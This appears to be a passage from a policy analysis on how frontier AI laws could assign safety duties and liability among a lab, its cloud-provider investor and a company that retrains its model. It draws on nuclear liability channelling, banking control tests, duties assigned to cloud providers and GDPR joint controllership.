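Uncertainty about whether a law applies is itself a problem. Under SB 53, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Both would be difficult under a rule that depended on the purpose of a deal.

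### Rules against avoidance

One remedy is to treat linked companies as one even if neither owns the other. California already does this for political donations. Under a rule reproduced in Justia's *2019 California Code* (2019), donations from several entities are added together if a majority of the same people direct them. An AI law could similarly combine the compute of companies whose training the same people direct. This would cover the 9×10^25 and 6×10^25 FLOP runs if the two companies shared a plan and managers.

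To cover the lab with three independent owners, a law would have to add up the owners' revenue whether or not they cooperate, much as the suspended Affiliates Rule adds up stakes. A lab could then acquire heavier duties because the revenue of an investor it barely knows went up. Each company would also need revenue figures that its partners may prefer to keep secret.

A substance-over-form test lets a regulator disregard a step whose only real purpose is to avoid a duty. American tax law has had a statutory version since 2010, which recognises some transactions only if they meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose apart from federal income tax. Under a similar rule for AI, a lab that delayed its licence fee by a day would probably fail the test, while one that distilled a model to cut running costs would pass.

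Deals with mixed motives are hard to judge, and companies may abandon harmless ones for fear of misjudging them. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a chilling effect on Chinese founders and investors, who can no longer rely on a move to Singapore to raise foreign money. Britain limits this risk in tax law by requiring the tax authority to consult an independent panel before applying the general anti-abuse rule. An AI regulator could also rule on a deal in advance, but it would need enough expert staff to answer before the financing fell through.

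Legislators could instead define control and presume that it exists above a certain level. California's *Health and Safety Code section 79875*, reproduced by Public.Law, defines control much as securities law does, but also treats anyone with more than 50% of the votes as having it. Adding this definition to SB 53 would make the law clearer but would probably still leave out the Cloud Company.

A rebuttable presumption goes further, because it treats a company as having control until someone proves otherwise. State insurance laws commonly presume that a company controls an insurer if it holds about 10% or more of the votes. An AI law could presume control if a company holds at least 25% of a lab's equity, voting or nonvoting, or supplies more than half of its training compute. The Lab would then have to add the Cloud Company's revenue to its own unless it could show that the Cloud Company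 had no power to direct it. This puts the burden of proof on the companies that have the contracts. But passive investors such as pension funds would have to prove that they were passive, and some partners would keep their stakes at 24% to avoid the presumption.

Ownership disclosure is less burdensome than any of these. Under the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, so outsiders can see who is missing. If the duty covered every frontier developer, and major lenders and chip suppliers as well as owners, the regulator would learn of the Cloud Company's stake and contracts.

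The companies would have to reveal commercial secrets, at least to the regulator. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day would also need to rise, since $365,000 a year is little to a lab that spends billions. Disclosure would not give the Cloud Company any safety duties, but without it a regulator might not learn enough about the deal to apply the other rules.

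## Which rule for assigning safety duties would work best?

Even when a regulator knows which companies contributed to a model, the law must specify what each company has to do. Legislators could make one company answer for everything, regulate companies instead of models, or hold a partner responsible once its influence passes a set level. They could also give each company duties that match its work, or make partners share responsibility for what they decide together.

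Dividing duties by function seems to fit a jointly built model best, because each duty goes to a company that can perform it. But one company has to take on any duties the others don't, and the division does not ensure that anyone can afford to compensate victims.

### One company answers for everything

A nuclear power station has a designer, a builder, a fuel supplier and many equipment makers, but in much of Europe only its operator has to compensate the victims of an accident. This rule, which lawyers call channelling, is the central rule of the Paris Convention, a treaty among 16 countries. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) defines the operator as whoever a public authority has designated or recognised as such. The operator is liable even if it did nothing wrong, and victims can sue only the operator or,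 in some countries, its insurer.

National law must normally set the operator's liability at €700 million or more per accident, and the operator must have insurance or other financial security to cover it. The treaty's official explanation, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), gives two main reasons for channelling liability to the operator. If victims could sue suppliers, every supplier would have to insure against the same accident, which would use up scarce insurance. Victims would also face long lawsuits to establish who was at fault.

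Both reasons apply to AI. A family harmed by the Lab's model would sue the Lab without having to prove what the Cloud Company's board observer had heard. An authority could also settle doubtful cases in advance. For example, before SpaceX bought Cursor, a regulator could have named one of the two companies as the operator of their joint model.

The main objection is that a supplier pays nothing even if its defective part caused the accident, unless its contract with the operator expressly requires it to pay. Under a similar rule for AI, Megan Garcia could have sued Character Technologies but not Google, no matter what Google's engineers had known about the model.

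Under channelling, an operator could still use a contract to make a supplier pay its share, but the Lab would struggle to get such terms from the Cloud Company because it needs the company's chips and money. Suppliers also place a high value on being protected from liability. India's 2010 nuclear liability law let operators recover money from the makers of defective equipment, and American and French reactor makers built nothing there over the next 15 years, although price was also an obstacle.

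The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a compromise. Victims can sue any company that was at fault, but the reactor operator's insurance pays on behalf of whichever company loses. Each large reactor site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion.

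This kind of pool would be harder to build for AI, because the United States has more than 90 reactors but only a handful of frontier labs. If eight labs shared a $16 billion pool equally, each would have to guarantee $2 billion, ten times the Lab's annual revenue. The Lab could do that only with the backing of a richer company, such as the Cloud Company.

If nuclear fuel passes through several sites and causes damage at the last one, the Convention exempts the earlier operators from liability. Under a similar rule for AI, the Modifier alone would be liable for its retrained version, even if the fault was already in the Lab's weights. Labs could then release risky models through small licensees to avoid liability.

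Under the Convention, an operator can take over liability for a shipment only if it has a direct economic interest in the material. This prevents a similar trick in transport, where companies would choose an operator just because its insurance is cheap. An AI version would also need a minimum level of insurance for every operator.

Channelling determines only who pays for damage. Nuclear operators get their safety duties from licences and inspectors, so a legislature that copied the Convention would still have to decide who tests a model and who protects its weights.

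### Regulating the company instead of the model

Another approach is to regulate everything a frontier AI company does. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that a law should apply to a company based on how much it spends on AI, regardless of its models' properties. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

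Training compute can be a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but SB 1047's compute threshold would almost certainly not have covered it. Compute is also getting harder to count, because a law has to specify whether to include failed runs and the compute used to generate training data.

Some dangers don't come from any one model. A thief could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage a lab's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance, where American law regulates whole institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators can approve products one at a time because a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

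A company-wide duty would also avoid arguments about when a retrained model becomes a new one. The company would regularly report major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and report major decisions as it made them.

The obvious way to avoid such a law is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have tools to deal with this, including veil piercing and the control tests in banking law. They add that bad-faith attempts would be easy to notice because there are so few frontier companies.

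This works well for a company that splits itself up, but it does not help when the partners are independent companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan refer to "closely related groups of entities" and to related companies "acting in concert", but their sample definition mentions only an individual or entity and has no rule for an independent investor or cloud supplier.

Whether the law applied to the Lab would depend on when it spent its $3 billion. Spread evenly over three years, that is exactly $1 billion a year, which does not exceed the $1 billion threshold. If it spent $0.6 billion, $0.9 billion and then $1.5 billion, the law would apply to it by the third year. The Modifier's retraining cost about $110 million, so the law would not apply to it unless it spent much more on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention an alternative trigger of $100 million of training compute for a single model,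 which the Modifier would narrowly meet.

The Cloud Company would have no duties just for financing the Lab, because the Lab did the spending. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models of their own. If the law applied to them for that reason, and its duties covered all their risky frontier AI activities, those duties could extend to how they stored and sold another lab's models. A law that covered only a company's own models would not regulate that storage and sale.

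Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. They answer that the leading labs would still need special oversight, but concede that they have no very good answer for the lower-spending companies, which could include the Modifier.

A more recent proposal, described in a Lawfare article, would also regulate companies, but through an industry self-regulatory organisation. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, subject to appeal to a government agency and then to federal court. The executive branch is considering the idea. As the article describes it, investors and cloud suppliers would be members only if they also developed frontier models, so the same gap would remain unless the government widened the membership.

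### A graded test of control

Like Ball's draft statute, American banking law treats an investor as controlling a bank if it holds 25% of any class of voting shares, can choose a majority of the directors, or has a "controlling influence". Congress added the last test in 1970 because it feared that investors could direct a bank without meeting either of the other two, according to the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), which revised the rules for applying that test.

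The 2020 rules presume that an investor controls a company when the investor has certain combinations of votes and other ties to the company. The more votes the investor has, the fewer or weaker the other ties need to be. The table gives the main examples from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021).

| Investor's share of votes | Additional ties, any one of which creates a presumption of control |
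|---|---|
| 5% or more | A quarter of the board; its employee as chief executive; business worth 10% of the bank's revenue or expenses; a contractual right that significantly restricts the bank's decisions |
| 10% or more | More than a quarter of a committee that can bind the bank; business worth 5% of revenue or expenses; business on terms that differ from the market's |
| 15% or more | Its representative as chair of the board; one of its people in senior management; business worth 2% of revenue or expenses |
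| 25% or more | None needed, because the statute treats this as control |

The Federal Reserve also presumes that an investor controls a bank, regardless of how many votes the investor holds, if it has at least a third of the bank's total equity, has a contract that lets it direct the bank's general management, or includes the bank in its consolidated accounts.

Suppose the Lab pays the Cloud Company $900 million a year for chips, which is 75% of the Lab's total expenses of $1.2 billion. Under this test, the Cloud Company would then need only 5% of the votes for a regulator to presume that it controls the Lab. In the original example it has no votes, but the regulator would presume control anyway because its 40% stake is more than a third of the equity. If it reduced its stake to 33%, neither presumption would apply, although the Lab would depend on it as much as before.

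The Federal Reserve could still find control from the facts as a whole, but it generally doesn't expect to unless one of the presumptions applies, as Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* also notes. An AI version of the rule would have to count large supply contracts toward control, even for a partner without votes.

No control test would establish who is responsible for the Modifier's version of the model, so that version would need a separate rule. The Modifier and the Lab aren't linked by ownership, and a licence to retrain a model doesn't give either company power over the other.

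The graded test has an advantage over the state frontier laws because it can place duties on the controlling company itself. In banking, a company that controls a bank must submit to examinations, meet capital requirements and serve as a source of financial strength for the bank. A similar AI rule could make the Cloud Company pay if the Lab could not, as well as adding the Cloud Company's revenue to the Lab's.

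Some commenters on the Federal Reserve's proposal objected that low thresholds would deter investment, including banks' investments in technology start-ups. They also argued that the presumptions wrongly treated influence over a business deal as influence over the whole company. The Federal Reserve answered that its rules mostly followed its existing practice and made that practice easier to predict. But it seems to have conceded one point. The proposal had also counted business that met a threshold of 2–10% of the investor's revenue or expenses, but the final rule considers only the bank's revenue or expenses.

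That change would matter for AI because a supplier that depends on one lab for much of its revenue, as SpaceX appears to depend on Anthropic, has a strong reason to influence that lab. The final rule does not account for that kind of dependence.

After a finding, an investor has 30 days to dispute it, apply for approval or submit a plan for ending the relationship, and it can ask for a hearing. Hearings are rare, according to the law firm Goodwin (2019), because investors treat the presumptions as fixed limits and arrange their deals to stay below them. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2020), found that many bank investors structure their stakes to avoid supervision. Some of these investors may really have given up influence, which is partly the purpose of the rule.

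The treatment of contracts is the most useful detail for AI safety. The definition reproduced by CustomsMobile covers rights that let an investor significantly restrict a company's decisions, such as a ban on new lines of business. It does not cover a duty to consult the investor regularly, notify it of important events or comply with the law. A cloud company could therefore require a lab to report safety incidents without being presumed to control the lab. The definition would probably cover a veto over releases, so an investor with 5% of the votes would have a reason to refuse that veto.

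### Duties that follow the work

A law could give each safety duty to the company that does the relevant work, instead of deciding who controls the Lab. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for companies that supply computing capacity. It proposes that they secure models against theft, keep records of large customers' use, verify what those customers report and, in some cases, cut off those that break the rules. These duties would add to a developer's own duties without replacing them.

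The idea has precedents in airlines, which check passengers' identities, and banks, which keep records and report suspicious payments. Cloud companies already collect much of the information they would need, because they bill customers for their use of chips. Heim and colleagues expect that cloud companies could use billing and basic technical data to estimate how much compute a customer used and whether the customer was training a model or running one.

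This could fix a weakness in the present laws, which rely on companies' own compute figures, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Suppose the Lab reported that training its model took 9×10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold. If the Cloud Company's records showed 100,000 chips running for two months, a regulator could calculate that the real figure was probably about twice as high. The same records could help the Modifier learn how much compute the original model took, which it needs to know under the EU's one-third rule.

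*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the duties of AI companies in a similar way. They would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. A law could divide these and other duties among the three companies as follows:

| Work | Matching duties | Who would have them |
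|---|---|---|
| Setting the goals of training and starting it | Notify the regulator and assess the risks | The Lab, and the Modifier for its retraining |
| Running the computers | Verify large customers, keep records of use and obey an order to stop | The Cloud Company |
| Holding a copy of the weights | Protect them from theft | The Lab, the Modifier and anyone else with a copy |
| Deciding on release | Carry out tests and publish the results | The Lab and the Modifier, each for its own version |
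| Managing customers' accounts | Watch for misuse and report it | Whoever manages them, including a marketplace |

The Cloud Company would have its safety duties for as long as it supplied the chips, even if it sold its 40% stake or declined to attend safety meetings.

The main weakness of this approach is that it can leave a danger outside both companies' duties. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that without access to a customer's code and data, a cloud company can't currently tell what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. The Cloud Company could keep perfect records of a training run while the Lab skipped its biological tests. Each company could also blame the other if the model caused harm.

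A law could make one company, normally the one that decides on release, responsible for every duty that nobody else has. That company would also have to check that its partners had carried out their own duties. The Lab would have this role for its own model, and the Modifier would have it for the retrained one.

It is less certain that a cloud company would report its own customer. The Cloud Company owns 40% of the Lab and earns money from every training run, so it would lose money by stopping one. Inspections by the regulator and penalties for false records would help. Heim and colleagues add that a lab with its own data centres should not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. But such a lab would then be checking itself, so an outsider would have to check it instead.

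*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes requiring cloud companies to refuse large amounts of computing to anyone they haven't verified. That would in practice let a few large companies, several of which compete with the labs they serve, delay a rival. Requiring cloud companies to refuse service only when a regulator orders it would reduce this risk but would be slower.

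Evidence that such duties work in practice is limited. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order showed such reporting to be feasible, but concedes that nobody had tested its accuracy against customers trying to evade it. Even the claim of feasibility seems overstated, because Commerce had only proposed its rule for cloud companies when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

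The export rule of November 2026 is a better test, since it already makes cloud companies check their large customers. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also showed that a cloud company can cut off a model within hours. But Anthropic had asked Amazon to do it, and a cloud company might act more slowly against a customer that objected.

Labs could also move their training to countries without these duties, and foreign governments may distrust American cloud companies that report to the US government. Heim and colleagues therefore consider international adoption essential to their scheme.

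### Shared responsibility

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides why and how to process personal data is a controller. Companies that decide this together are joint controllers and share responsibility. They must agree who carries out which duties and make the main points of that agreement available to the people whose data they use. A person can still exercise their rights against any of the companies, and can claim full compensation from any that shares responsibility for the damage.

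The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this idea broadly, in cases that began under the GDPR's predecessor. In 2018 it held Wirtschaftsakademie, a German training company, jointly responsible with Facebook for processing the personal data of visitors to the company's Facebook page, though not necessarily to the same degree. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. Wirtschaftsakademie never saw the personal data, but it had set up the page and could choose criteria for the statistics.

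A year later the court limited how far joint responsibility extends. Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they didn't click it. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

This approach would suit AI partnerships because a company may have a say over one decision but not another. If the Cloud Company had to approve each release, it would share responsibility for releasing the model but not for training it. Microsoft would have shared responsibility for releasing GPT-4 if its joint safety board with OpenAI really had to approve the launch. In the original example, the Cloud Company only rents out chips, so it would be more like what the GDPR calls a processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions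 and has fewer duties.

The Modifier chose its own data and goals, so it would be solely responsible for the retraining. The Lab would share that responsibility if the two companies had planned the work together.

In another 2018 case, about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took during home visits, the court described a joint controller as someone who influences data processing for their own purposes and so helps determine how and why it happens. That comes close to a test of de facto influence. Applied to AI, this test could cover a partner that had no votes or formal veto but helped make the decision.

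However, a partner may share responsibility for something it cannot change. Wirtschaftsakademie could not alter Facebook's cookies, so its only real choice was whether to keep its page. After the ruling, Facebook published a standard agreement that page owners could accept but not negotiate. A dominant AI partner could write a similar agreement for a small lab.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it lets a regulator start with the company within its reach. A German court held in 2019 that the authorities could act against Wirtschaftsakademie without first pursuing Facebook, because this was a quicker way to protect visitors. But the regulator had ordered the company to close its page in 2011, and a court did not finally uphold the order until 2021. An AI regulator could not wait ten years to learn who was responsible for a model.

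Sharing a duty can also lead each company to assume that another has done the work. An AI version of the rule should therefore require partners to name one company for each task before training begins. The regulator would need to see the agreement and be able to reject it if it assigned testing to a company without testers.

### How the proposals compare

The ratings below are judgements about how each rule would probably work for frontier AI, because no country has fully applied any of them to it.

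| | One company | Whole companies | Graded control | By function | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | High once an authority names the company | High, except for groups | High for votes, lower for contracts | Fairly high | Low until courts rule |
| Preventing harm | Weak unless the named company can act | Good inside a lab | Indirect | Strong | Good if tasks are clear |
| Access to information | Depends on its contracts | Good about the lab | Good about ownership | Best, because each company holds its own records | Good if partners must exchange records |
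| Ability to pay | Good only with insurance | No better than now | Good if the controller must pay | No better than now | Good if each owes the full amount |
| Effect on oversight | Suppliers can review without risk | Little | Discourages vetoes | Makes some checks compulsory | May discourage involvement |
| Resistance to avoidance | Good if a regulator chooses the company | Good against sham splits | Investors stay below the limits | Good, except for moves abroad | Good, but slow to enforce |

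Functional duties prevent harm best because they don't depend on who owns the Lab. They also give a regulator several places to intervene. If the Lab ignored an order to stop training, the regulator could order the Cloud Company to cut off the Lab's access to chips.

Channelling would help oversight by removing the Cloud Company's incentive to avoid safety decisions, since the company could read every test result and object to a launch without taking on any liability. But it would also have less to lose by ignoring the results. Functional duties deal with this more directly by requiring the company to make certain checks.

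Neither company-based regulation nor functional duties would do much to help victims get compensation, because neither would give the Lab more money to pay them. A legislature that wants victims to be paid has to require insurance or make someone richer liable for what the Lab can't pay.

### Which rules can be combined

Company-based regulation and functional duties are easy to combine. Regulators could use a spending threshold to determine which labs need a full safety framework, and apply separate rules to anyone who runs a large training cluster or holds the weights of a frontier model. The Modifier could then have duties for its own version even though it spent far less than $1 billion. Those duties should be lighter if its changes are small, because otherwise every company that fine-tunes a frontier model would need a safety department.

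The graded control test could have a supporting role. Ball and Ramakrishnan already rely on banking tests to stop companies from splitting their spending. A law could also use the test to decide when a partner must guarantee a lab's debts to victims. The Cloud Company would then have to guarantee the Lab's debts because of its 40% stake, and verify the Lab's compute because it ran the chips. If the law decided these duties separately, a mistake about control would not leave the model unsupervised.

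Shared responsibility works best as an exception for decisions that two companies make together, such as a release that both must approve. If it applied to every partner with some influence, companies would spend years in court over which of them had influence. A partner might also give up a useful veto to avoid sharing the liability, unless the law protected careful reviewers with a safe harbour.

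Exclusive channelling is the hardest rule to combine with the others. Under the Paris Convention, a victim can sue only the operator, while under the GDPR, each joint controller can owe the full amount, so a law can't apply both rules to the same claim. The Price-Anderson approach is easier to combine, because several companies can be legally liable while one insurance policy pays for all of them. The operator's insurer could then charge more if the operator's partners were careless, which would give those partners some reason to improve.

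In the invented case, a combined law might require the Lab to file a safety framework, test its model and carry any duty that no other company had. The Cloud Company would verify the Lab's compute, secure its data centre and act on an order to stop. It would share responsibility for releases only if it had to approve them. The Modifier would test its retrained version and protect its copy of the weights. The Lab and the Modifier would each need insurance, and the Cloud Company would guarantee the Lab's share unless it could show that it lacked control.

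This would be more complicated than SB 53, and the cost would fall most heavily on small labs that depend on several partners. A legislature with few expert staff could start by assigning the functional duties and making one company responsible for the rest, then add the insurance once insurers knew how to price the risk. It would have to define the functions broadly enough to cover new ways of working. For example, if labs began to train models across thousands of small data centres, no single cloud company would have the records to verify the total.
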